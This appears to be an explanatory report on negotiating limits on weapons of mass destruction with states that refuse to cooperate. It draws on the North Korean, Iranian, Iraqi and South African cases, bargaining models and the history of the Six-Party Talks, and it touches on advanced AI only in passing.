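# Negotiating limits on dangerous technologies with states that refuse to cooperate

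## Terms, cases and what counts as success

Since the 1960s, governments have used treaties, inspections, sanctions, aid and occasionally air strikes to try to keep one another from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most states accepted the limits. A few refused them, broke them or would not discuss them, and negotiating with those few has become a specialized practice with a mixed record. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes the same problem harder, because the states whose consent matters most include those leading its development.

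A state is non-cooperative on an issue if it refuses talks, refuses limits, or breaks limits it has accepted. The term describes conduct, so it can apply to a great power as well as an isolated dictatorship, and a state can be non-cooperative on one issue while cooperating on another. This conduct takes four forms.

Some governments will not meet. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Aktuálně.cz's *Trump zvažoval nečekané ústupky. Kim mu ani nezvedl telefon*, the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, did not answer President Trump's calls in late 2026, and a North Korean diplomat at the United Nations put down a personal letter from Trump without opening it. The North Koreans did name conditions for a meeting, however, and Washington rejected them.

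Other governments join negotiations but reject the proposed limits. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, the five nuclear powers inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty did this at the treaty's review conference in May 2026. Its statement on the outcome, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026), faulted their "intransigence" and reported no new commitments on growing nuclear dangers.

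A government may also accept limits and cheat. North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994, but in 2002 evidence surfaced that it had an undisclosed programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. Finally, a state may stay outside the treaty. India and Pakistan never joined, so their 1998 nuclear tests did not violate it. States move between these forms of refusal, as North Korea has by cheating, leaving the treaty and ceasing to respond to attempts at contact.

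Whether a state is labelled uncooperative depends on who is judging it. In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its obligations (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, and Russia, China and Niger opposed it. Iran's mission called it political and blamed American and Israeli aggression for the situation. By November Iran was refusing to discuss the return of inspectors while Trump threatened new strikes, according to an Associated Press report summarised in The Insider's *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов, пока США угрожают новыми ударами*.

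Calling a state uncooperative means little without specifying the limit and the year. In Iran's case, both sides can cite facts. The day before Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed, over years of investigation, to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. But Iran shut inspectors out of its enrichment plants after the bombing. And on an earlier limit, it was the United States that quit, leaving the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 although Iran was complying. Davenport (2025) makes this point in *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* when discussing the damage to American credibility.

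### The treaty, the agency and the Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970, and the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 191 parties. Its articles, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, set out a trade. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and to accept inspection. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article IX reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. A state that built weapons later, such as India, can therefore join only by giving them up. Any party may leave on three months' notice if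 it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. When North Korea announced its exit in January 2003, it argued that it owed no further notice because it had already served nearly all of the period after an earlier announcement, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011).

The treaty has no inspectors of its own, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), established in 1957 and based in Vienna, does the inspecting. The agency's inspections and accounting checks are called safeguards. Under a standard agreement, the agency verifies that a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that if the state has also accepted a supplementary agreement called an Additional Protocol, the agency can draw the wider conclusion that all of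 the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

The IAEA's statute requires inspectors to report a violation to the director-general, who must report it to the 35-member Board of Governors, which must report it to the Security Council, as described in Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. In practice, the governments on the board act slowly. In June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance and declared that the matter raised questions for the Security Council (text in the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2025), but it sent the report only after a second vote fifteen months later. The procedure is rarely used. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history up to that year.

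The agency also cannot force its way into nuclear sites. It estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the 2025 attacks, enough for ten weapons after further enrichment, but it does not know how much survives. In November 2026 its inspectors had access to only one Iranian nuclear site, the Bushehr power plant, according to Outlook India's *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb*.

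The UN Security Council is responsible for compulsion. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures short of force, from a partial trade ban to cutting all transport and diplomatic links, and if those prove inadequate it may authorise military action. Every UN member has agreed in advance, under Article 25 in the United Nations' *Chapter V*, to carry out the Council's decisions, so UN sanctions bind even states that have no quarrel with the target.

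A Security Council decision needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. A permanent member that dislikes a measure but does not want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Voting System* sets out. The Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself as well as against its friends. China and Russia have shielded North Korea from additional sanctions in recent years, as Davenport notes, and Murphy thought Council action against Iran unlikely for the same reason. Governments that cannot get a UN decision impose their own sanctions. These bind only their own firms, unless the governments add secondary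 sanctions, which penalise firms or banks in third countries that deal with the target.

### Six delegations, two sides

The format of a negotiation is the set of choices about who takes part, who chairs or carries messages, what is on the agenda and how the parties decide. Lee and Roehrig (2023), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the North Korean talks, distinguish multiparty from multilateral negotiations, which people often confuse. Any negotiation with more than two parties is multiparty. It is multilateral only if each party speaks for its own interests and the parties do not fall into camps. If they fall into two camps, the negotiation is still bilateral, however many delegations attend.

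The Six-Party Talks, which began in 2003, are their example of a bilateral negotiation. North Korea was on one side, and the United States, South Korea, Japan, China and Russia were on the other because all five wanted North Korea without nuclear weapons. The five had to bargain among themselves as well as with North Korea, since they needed to agree on their priorities before they could make an offer that would hold. They never quite did. Treating them as one side was partly wishful, because China and the United States differed on their main goals, and a contributor to the same book describes Beijing as alternately supporting and sabotaging the effort.

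The NPT's review conferences are closer to the multilateral kind. They work by consensus, so one determined objector can block an agreement. In 2026 the parties could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's non-compliance. When the conference president then asked for a procedural agreement, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

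### Four measures of success

A negotiation can be judged by whether the sides signed an agreement, whether the programme stopped or shrank, whether the talks gained time, or whether they avoided a war. Negotiations often succeed by one of these measures and fail by another, as the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea shows.

According to *Bombs, Carrots, and Sticks*, an early 2005 assessment by Cortright and Lopez, North Korea halted its plutonium production and let monitors in. In exchange, the United States, South Korea and Japan promised fuel oil, new power reactors and the beginnings of diplomatic recognition. The deal was a success by the first measure, but Lee and Roehrig list five agreements on North Korea's weapons between 1992 and 2012 and judge that the goal grew ever more distant.

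The deal only partly limited North Korea's nuclear programme. Monitors confirmed the plutonium freeze, but the enrichment effort stayed hidden. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea resumed reprocessing, the step that separates plutonium from spent fuel. *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man* (Croucher, 2026) cites estimates from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, that the country had about 60 warheads by 2026 and material for at least 30 more.

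The deal kept North Korea from producing new plutonium for about eight years. The value of that delay depends on how many bombs North Korea would otherwise have built, which nobody can check. It is even harder to judge whether the deal prevented a war. None came, but the agreement deserves credit for that only if war was otherwise likely.

Other cases succeeded and failed in different ways. Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 declaring a permanent end to military operations, but American forces were striking Iran again within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that mediators were still trying to restart the talks on 1 December. In Iraq, by contrast, sanctions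 and inspections ended the weapons programmes in the 1990s, on the evidence Cortright and Lopez assemble, but the United States invaded in 2003 anyway.

Whether a case counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. In 2005, the same two scholars counted Ukraine as a success on every measure because it gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil and got aid and promises about its borders in return. Russia, one of the states that made those promises, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine still has no nuclear weapons, so it remains a success on that measure, but no longer on avoiding war.

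### The cases that go missing

Selection effects can also distort the lessons of past cases. They arise when the process that picks the cases is connected to the result. The connection is close for sanctions, because a government that gives way to the threat never appears among the sanctioned. The governments that do appear had already heard the threat and decided to endure the sanctions.

Studies of imposed sanctions can greatly understate how well a sanctions policy works. Suppose twenty governments consider a weapons programme, knowing that sanctions will follow. Twelve drop the idea. Eight go ahead and face sanctions, and two of those later give in. Counting only the imposed sanctions gives two successes in eight, or 25 percent, yet fourteen of the twenty governments, or 70 percent, ended up without a programme. But some of the twelve might have lost interest anyway. If five would have,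 the policy changed nine of the fifteen decisions it could have changed, or 60 percent. Researchers can count the sanctioned governments but can only guess how many of the others would have lost interest without the threat.

Real cases that might belong in the missing group are hard to spot because they look uneventful. According to a case study that Davenport reviews, West Germany joined the NPT in 1969 under a mix of American penalties and incentives, but few people today would think to list it with North Korea.

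Comparisons between tools have the same weakness. Cortright and Lopez conclude that inducements (benefits offered for restraint) have generally served American non-proliferation aims better than sanctions. They may be right, but if governments tend to offer inducements to states already wavering and save sanctions for those determined to resist, inducements would have the better record even if the two tools were equally effective.

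Most of the seven cases below are of the dug-in kind, though Ukraine and South Africa are partial exceptions. In the row on Ukraine, "security assurances" are promises not to attack a state, or to act if someone else attacks it. They are weaker than an alliance treaty.

| Case | Years | Format | Main tools | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992–2026 | Talks with the US; Six-Party Talks; leaders' summits | Fuel, promised reactors, sanctions | Plutonium freeze to 2002; about 60 warheads by 2026 |
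| Iran | 2003–2026 | Three European states, then six powers; US talks through mediators | Sanctions and relief from them, air strikes | Limits in 2015; US exit in 2018; war; uranium stock unverified |
| Libya | 1990s–2003 | Talks with the US and Britain | UN sanctions, seizure of a cargo, promise of normal trade | Agreed in 2003 to dismantle its programmes |
| Iraq | 1990–2003 | Security Council demands, UN inspectors | Total sanctions, inspections, force | Programmes ended in the 1990s; invasion in 2003 |
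| Syria (chemical weapons) | 2013–2014 | US–Russian talks, then international inspectors | Threat of air strikes, Russian pressure | Declared stock removed; chemical attacks continued |
| Ukraine | 1992–1996 | Three-way talks with the US and Russia | Aid, reactor fuel, security assurances | All warheads sent to Russia; Russian attacks from 2014 |
| South Africa | 1989–1993 | No formal talks; its own decision | Isolation, conciliatory gestures | Weapons dismantled; joined the NPT in 1991 |

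## Why a state refuses, and what it would accept

Two governments can refuse the same limit for different reasons, so an offer that would satisfy one may be worthless to the other. For example, a promise not to invade means little to a government that keeps its programme running because its nuclear agency is too powerful to close. Much writing on arms control concerns the technical problem of proving compliance without helping spies, but Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the sides must first be open to a deal, at least in principle. A negotiator therefore has to start by finding out whether they are, and on what terms.

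Most dangerous programmes exist because a government fears attack, wants the standing that a weapon brings, serves domestic groups that depend on the programme, or wants something to trade. Outsiders easily overlook the last motive because it can look like an ordinary drive for the bomb. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015), a dissertation on bargaining with nuclear technology, found that even American allies had used their programmes this way. In the 1960s Italy played up the prospect of building nuclear weapons to get more military assistance, and Japan did so to get Okinawa back.

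| Motive | Signs to look for | What the state might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of attack | Work speeds up after a threat or the loss of an ally; the armed forces plan for the weapon's use | Security assurances, withdrawal of nearby forces |
| Prestige | Public tests and displays; complaints about unequal treatment | Recognition, a civilian programme it can show off |
| Domestic interests | The budget survives after the threat fades; nobody has worked out what the weapon is for | New work for the scientists, trade benefits for other groups |
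| Bargaining leverage | Work pauses at technical milestones; officials advertise the capability and name a price | Some of that price, in return for a verified halt |

None of these signs is conclusive. A pause may mean that the government wants to bargain, that its engineers are stuck, or that it is building the capacity to make many weapons quickly later. Motives also change. South Africa began enriching uranium to profit from its large deposits and later used the technology for bombs. It usually helps to look at how a programme changed after other events, such as a neighbour's army withdrawing or a new finance minister taking office.

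### Who gains at home

Fear explains why many nuclear programmes began, but it explains less well why some ended. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, observed that the dangers facing states such as South Korea, Taiwan and Israel had stayed much the same for thirty years, while some of these states had changed their nuclear policy. Superpower protection was not decisive either. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa reversed course without it, and superpower commitments failed to persuade North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan or Israel to abandon their programmes.

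Solingen looked instead at the coalition of groups that keeps a government in power, and at how those groups earn their living. Some coalitions depend on exporters, large banks, finance officials and skilled workers. These groups need foreign markets, loans and technology, and since the 1970s a state that keeps its nuclear intentions ambiguous has had less access to all three. They also have reason to dislike a nuclear programme because it funds the state agencies and protected industries whose budgets they want to cut. Other coalitions depend on firms that compete with imports, state employees, some military establishments and, in parts of Asia and the Middle East, radical religious movements. These groups lose less from isolation and may profit from spending on the programme. Solingen therefore expected governments that were opening their economies to accept nuclear limits more readily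 than inward-looking ones.

She argues that democracy matters less than trade. Military governments in Argentina and Brazil began nuclear cooperation in 1980, while elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on disarming. Her argument covers only second-tier states, not the five original nuclear powers, so it gives little guidance on restraining a great power.

### South Africa as a test

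Solingen took her regional evidence from South Asia, the Korean peninsula, the Middle East and southern Latin America. Those regions don't include South Africa, the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and then destroyed all of it.

In 1974 South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, turned research on nuclear explosives for mining into a weapons programme. The next year Angola and Mozambique became independent, Cuban troops arrived in Angola, and Congress cut off secret American support for South Africa's intervention there. South Africa later built six bombs. F. W. de Klerk decided to scrap them after he became president in 1989 but didn't tell the public until 1993.

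In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) drew on dozens of interviews with the country's nuclear policymakers. He found the record consistent with an economic explanation, in which economic incentives influenced a government sensitive to outside pressure. He also found partial support for explanations based on security and bureaucratic interests. The timing of the main decisions fitted the security explanation, but the confusion about what the bombs were for did not. He concluded that the case could not show which theory was right because the theories' predictions overlapped.

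Two other changes coincided with de Klerk's decision. The threat receded, and de Klerk gave the end of the Cold War and the departure of 50,000 Cuban troops from Angola as his reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. White rule was also ending. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of the foreign pressure on South Africa, treats this as the main cause: the white leaders did not want Nelson Mandela's African National Congress to inherit the weapons. Babbage, in *White Elephants*, likewise argues that they wanted to constrain the next government.

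South Africa is hard to reconcile with Solingen's argument because the National Party both built the bombs and dismantled them, so no exporters' party had to defeat a nationalist one first. A defender could reply that the balance of interests inside the party may have shifted. But unless that shift was visible before the nuclear decision, the theory could explain any outcome. Pakistan is also a difficult case, because Solingen cited its new openness to joining the NPT as an example of a changing policy in 1994, and it tested nuclear weapons four years later.

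The coalition argument is probably most useful for predicting which governments will give up early. Governments still in dispute after decades often have the least to lose from isolation. In a later volume on sanctions and inducements, Solingen (2012) examined why self-reliant autocracies face sanctions more often.

South Africa also shows that pressure can stop a nuclear test without persuading a state to give up nuclear explosives. In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, and in August Moscow alerted Washington. American diplomats threatened serious consequences and showed the South Africans photographs. President Carter noted on a memo that the South Africans could lie about their plans to save face, provided there was no test. South Africa called off the test and pledged not to develop nuclear explosives, but it did not intend to keep the pledge.

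According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, South Africa's leaders believed the threats but doubted that signing the NPT would end the punishment. A government that expects the same sanctions with or without the bomb has little reason to give it up. Many of the governments demanding a signature were also punishing apartheid, and the two campaigns had become hard to separate. In June 1977 the IAEA's board removed South Africa from its seat with a resolution condemning the apartheid regime, and a binding UN arms embargo followed in November.

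### The commitment problem in numbers

Even a negotiator who understands a state's motive may be unable to reach a deal. Since a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, scholars have asked why governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the harm of war. Part of the answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

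Suppose a state and its rival dispute something worth 100, which they can divide between them. In a war, the winner would take all of it, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. The state has a 30 percent chance of winning now, and a weapon would raise that to 60 percent. If they fight now, the state can expect 30 minus 10, or 20, and the rival can expect 70 minus 10, or 60.

| Situation | State's chance of winning | State expects from war | Rival expects from war | State's share in deals both prefer to war at that point |
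|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30% | 20 | 60 | 20 to 40 |
| Programme halted partway | 40% | 30 | 50 | 30 to 50 |
| Weapon built | 60% | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |

Every row contains deals that are better than war, but the range of possible deals changes once the weapon is ready. From then on, the state will accept nothing below 50, which leaves the rival 50 at most. The rival can get 60 by fighting now, so it attacks.

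The state would like to prevent this, since war now leaves it with only 20. It could promise to take a share of just 35 even after building the weapon. But once armed, it could expect 50 from war and would have reason to demand more than 35. The rival can foresee this, so a promise alone won't work.

A verified halt can make a deal possible. If the programme stops where the state's chance of winning is 40 percent, the state needs a share of at least 30 percent. The rival needs 60 percent, which it could get by attacking today, so it will leave the state no more than 40 percent. Any division that gives the state between 30 and 40 percent is at least as good as war for both. The state would do better by finishing the weapon unnoticed, so the deal depends on the rival's ability to catch the state in time.

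The halt also has to come early enough. If the state has a 50 percent chance of winning, it would insist on at least 40 and the rival would concede at most 40, so only one division would satisfy both, and past that point none would.

The example assumes that both sides know the odds, but American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. It also assumes that war settles the dispute for good, although bombing may only delay a programme. It leaves out ministers who would lose office by giving way, as well as allies and outside suppliers. Nuclear weapons are also better at deterring attack than at winning wars, so "chance of winning" is only a rough measure of bargaining power.

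Perhaps the most serious omission is that the state's rival can also break its word. A real state that halts its programme must worry that its rival will then attack or reimpose sanctions. Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal when the United States left it.

### When inspectors see too much

If a verified halt can leave both sides better off, such agreements should be common, but they are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating may also see how to attack it. They consider fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation, since a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

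In one model of arms control, a state may arm while another watches it, either with its own spies and satellites or through inspections that the first state allows. Monitoring has to catch cheating reliably enough to deter it, without revealing so much about the first state's defences that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and then the two sides cannot agree.

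Using the earlier numbers, suppose inspectors learn where the halted state's air defences are, and its chance of winning a war falls from 40 to 15 percent. The rival could then expect 75 from an attack, so it would accept no deal that left the state more than 25. The state could expect 30 by keeping the inspectors out and fighting at its old odds, so it refuses inspection even if it has no plan to build the weapon.

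If inspections gave no such advantage, a deal would always exist in the model, however tempting the weapon. Inspections must be more intrusive for small items that a state can make quickly, at many sites, or under cover of civilian work than for large ones. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons. AI shares features with both, since data centres are large but models are easy to copy.

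Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites belonging to its Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

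Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The tapes help explain Saddam's behaviour, but they cannot establish that conclusion because they don't show what Washington would have done with a clean report. American suspicion also had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

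The trade-off also helps explain which arms the great powers limited between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties restricted large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because it feared they would reveal how low its stocks of arms were, and France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

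A state that refuses one form of inspection will sometimes accept another. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place, but later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The eventual treaty allowed narrower access. For a missile plant, the Americans designed a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

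When a state refuses inspection, the negotiator should find out which sites it is protecting and offer an inspection that exposes less. If the state also refuses inspections that would keep its unrelated secrets safe, there is more reason to suspect it of cheating.

### How far the programme has got

The worked example implied that a halt can come too late, and Volpe reached a similar view from the historical record. A state that bargains with its nuclear programme has to convince others both that it might build the bomb and that it will stop if it gets something in return. Each technical step makes the threat more believable but the promise less believable.

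Volpe therefore finds a "sweet spot" for bargaining when a state first becomes able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel. Before then, it has little to offer in a deal. After that, it must accept increasingly burdensome restrictions to show that it has really stopped, and the programme becomes harder to reverse as it matures.

Japan in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 both bargained while their nuclear capability was fairly low, and both were willing to give assurances. By 2007 North Korea had a much more advanced programme and was reluctant to disable it. Volpe's study of Iran suggests that a state with an advanced programme can still reach a deal, but it has to give up a lot at the start for modest rewards.

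This rests on three detailed cases, one of which is an American ally. A government that pushes on past the sweet spot may also have been more determined from the beginning and hard to stop at any point, in which case the stage of its programme would not explain the outcome. A believable promise can also be dishonest. North Korea's assurances in 1994 were good enough to get a deal, which its hidden enrichment programme later destroyed.

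South Africa's case fits poorly with the idea that good timing leads a state to settle. The country's pilot enrichment plant had been fully working for only five months when the Kalahari crisis broke, which should have been a good time to settle. But its leaders gave empty pledges because they did not believe they would get relief in return.

### Questions to answer first

Before choosing who should sit at the table, a negotiator should be able to answer these questions, at least provisionally:

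- Which motive is keeping the programme going now, and what happened the last time the work sped up or slowed down?
- Who in the government gains from the programme, who loses from isolation, and can the losers overrule the winners?
- Does the state believe that the pressure would end if it complied, or does it think the demand is cover for another quarrel?
- How much further can the programme go before the rival would rather fight than accept a halt?
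- What must inspectors see, and what else would they learn by seeing it?
- Once the deal is in force, could either side do better by breaking it?

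## Choosing who sits at the table

A state's reason for refusing usually shows which government has to take part in the talks. North Korea's leaders said they feared an American attack, and only the United States could promise not to launch one. But China supplied much of the country's food and fuel, and any large aid package would need South Korean and Japanese money. These governments could all help bring about an agreement, but each had its own demands.

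Negotiations commonly take one of four formats. Two states can negotiate alone. A small set of states, called a contact group, can negotiate with one state on behalf of a larger community. The governments of a region can meet in a standing forum, and nearly all the world's governments can meet in a universal conference, such as an NPT review conference.

| Format | Leverage | Legitimacy | Secrecy | Speed | Who can block |
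|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Only what the two can offer or threaten | Weak among neighbours who must live with the result | High | Fast once both want a deal | Either side |
| Contact group | Adds the members' aid, sanctions and influence | Moderate, higher with Security Council backing | Moderate | Slower, since members also bargain with one another | Any member whose help the deal needs |
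| Regional forum | Mostly peer pressure | Strong within the region | Low | Slow | Any member, under consensus |
| Universal conference | Can set a rule for everyone but rarely enforce it | Strongest | Very low | Years | Any member, under consensus |

Requiring consensus is the main reason large meetings achieve so little. Suppose each government has a 95 percent chance of accepting a particular text, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them accept it is 90 percent with two governments, 74 percent with six, 25 percent with 27, and about one in 18,000 with the NPT's 191 parties. Real conferences do better because small states often follow their allies, and because the chair can weaken the text until nobody objects.

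The ASEAN Regional Forum is a security forum founded by South-East Asian states, with 27 participants. North Korea joined in 2000, and *Multilateral Engagement of North Korea* (Tan, 2017) notes that it is the only regional security body the country keeps attending when tensions are high. But the forum often softens the wording of its texts. When a South Korean warship sank in March 2010 and Seoul blamed a North Korean torpedo, the forum's chairman expressed "deep concerns" without naming North Korea.

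Two-party talks have done better on small problems. In *The Korean Peninsula and the Role of Multilateral Talks* (2005), Pritchard, a former American negotiator, lists three results that the United States obtained from North Korea in two-party talks in the 1990s. North Korea apologised to South Korea for a submarine incursion, let Americans inspect a suspected underground nuclear site (they found no nuclear work there) and stopped testing long-range missiles. Washington consulted Seoul throughout the submarine talks. None of the three results required North Korea to give up a weapon it already had.

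### Why Washington wanted six and Pyongyang wanted two

When the 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, North Korea asked to settle the dispute over enrichment with the United States alone. It blamed American hostility for the crisis, so it wanted the Americans to fix it. It also saw talks with more countries as a ploy to put collective pressure on it, according to Moon (2012), in *The Six Party Talks and Implications for a Northeast Asia Nuclear Weapons Free Zone*.

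The Bush administration saw the Agreed Framework as appeasement and did not want another deal like it. It also believed it needed the cooperation of North Korea's neighbours. Pritchard thought it was right to include more countries in the talks, but he believed Washington had done so mostly to avoid appearing to repeat President Clinton's "failure".

In January 2003 the United States proposed a meeting of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the two Koreas, Japan, Australia and the European Union. North Korea rejected the idea three days later.

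China then got the two sides to Beijing by making them incompatible promises. Its envoy, Qian Qichen, proposed five-party talks in Pyongyang in March, and when the North Koreans refused, he immediately proposed three-party talks instead. China quietly promised North Korea a private meeting with the Americans during the session, while assuring Washington that the talks would be truly three-way. To keep the two from comparing what they had been told, it asked Washington to send all messages about the talks through Beijing. When the North Korean delegate asked for his private meeting in April, the Americans, who were under strict instructions, refused, and the North Koreans went home.

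The compromise allowed direct contact between the United States and North Korea within a larger meeting. That summer Colin Powell, the secretary of state, got President Bush's permission for it, and on 1 August North Korea announced that it had itself proposed six-party talks with bilateral talks inside them. Washington had insisted on including South Korea and Japan, and Russia had insisted on taking part.

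American diplomats had used a similar arrangement in the 1990s, when the two Koreas, the United States and China were preparing for the Four-Party Talks on a permanent peace. North Korea would not meet South Korea alone, so the Americans organised a three-way meeting. Once everyone was comfortable, the Americans walked out in the middle of a session, leaving the two Korean delegations to carry on. The Four-Party Talks failed in 1999, when North Korea saw little benefit in them and stopped attending.

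At first the Bush administration made little use of the new permission. In the opening round of the Six-Party Talks, in August 2003, the American and North Korean delegates spoke for about thirty minutes in a corner of the plenary room. Washington did not make a concrete proposal until June 2004, after Japan's prime minister pressed Bush personally. By Pritchard's count, the six delegations met three times in the time the four parties had taken to hold nine sessions. In February 2005 North Korea suspended its participation and declared that it had made nuclear weapons.

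### The joint statement and the frozen bank accounts

North Korea returned to the talks that summer, and on 19 September 2005 the six governments agreed on a set of principles. In the *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2005), North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes and returning to the NPT. The United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking North Korea. The other five governments said they were willing to supply it with energy, and the United States and Japan undertook to move towards normal relations with it.

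All six would proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action". Each side would take a step as the other did, so neither had to deliver everything first. But they did not specify the steps or how anyone would check them. North Korea also wanted a civilian power reactor, which the others agreed to discuss "at an appropriate time".

Days before the statement, the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of helping North Korean front companies launder money and circulate counterfeit dollars, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern*. It proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for the bank. Foreign banks use these correspondent accounts to make payments in dollars, so other banks avoid dealing with a bank that may lose them. The Macau authorities froze 50 North Korean accounts holding $24 million,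 according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*.

In March 2006 American officials told a North Korean delegation in New York that the measure was regulatory and not a sanction on their country, according to *Treasury Briefs North Korea on U.S. Financial System Protections* (2006). The North Koreans were not persuaded. They boycotted the talks for nearly a year and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

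The Treasury may simply have been enforcing the law, but its timing undercut the American negotiators. Grzelczyk (2007), in *Dealing with a Nuclear North Korea*, cites Pritchard's later argument that some officials cared more about stopping North Korean counterfeiting than about building confidence. A delegation has trouble trading action for action when another part of its government controls one of the actions.

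### The steps of 2007

After the nuclear test, Washington became more willing to meet North Korea bilaterally, and in February 2007 the six governments agreed on specific steps. North Korea would close and seal its main nuclear site, Yongbyon, and readmit IAEA inspectors within 60 days. The others would begin delivering 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil in the same period, according to the text of *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007) in "The World and Japan" Database. They would then provide aid worth up to another 950,000 tons of oil while North Korea declared all its nuclear programmes and disabled its plants so that it could not quickly restart them.

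The parties also created five working groups, on denuclearization, North Korea's relations with the United States, its relations with Japan, energy aid, and regional security. They agreed that "in principle" progress in one group should not affect the others. This would have let the nuclear work continue while Japan and North Korea argued about Japanese citizens whom North Korean agents had abducted decades earlier. But Japan refused to contribute to the fuel aid while that dispute was unresolved.

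The frozen money caused another delay. Washington had promised to settle the matter within 30 days, but transferring the funds to another bank was difficult. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July, after it got the money. The U.S. Treasury still made its ban on Banco Delta Asia final. Washington lifted the ban 15 years after the original designation, according to NK News' *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering*.

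In October 2007 North Korea agreed to disable its facilities and declare its programmes by the end of the year (NCNK, *Six Party Talks, October 2007*, 2007). The U.S. State Department said that North Korea's removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism would depend on its doing both.

By then the six-party meetings mostly approved what the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, and his North Korean counterpart, Kim Kye-gwan, had worked out elsewhere. When North Korea would not declare its enrichment work or its nuclear dealings with other countries, the two men met in Singapore in April 2008. They agreed, according to the US-Korea Institute (2010), that North Korea would formally declare its plutonium programme and, in a separate confidential document, "acknowledge" American concerns about the rest.

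### The dispute over samples

In the declaration it delivered on 26 June 2008, North Korea reportedly claimed to have 30.8 kg of plutonium, while American intelligence agencies estimated 50 to 60 kg, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (2010). At about 6 kg per bomb, the difference was enough for three to five weapons. Inspectors could test the claim by sampling the reactor and its waste, which contain evidence of how much plutonium the site has produced.

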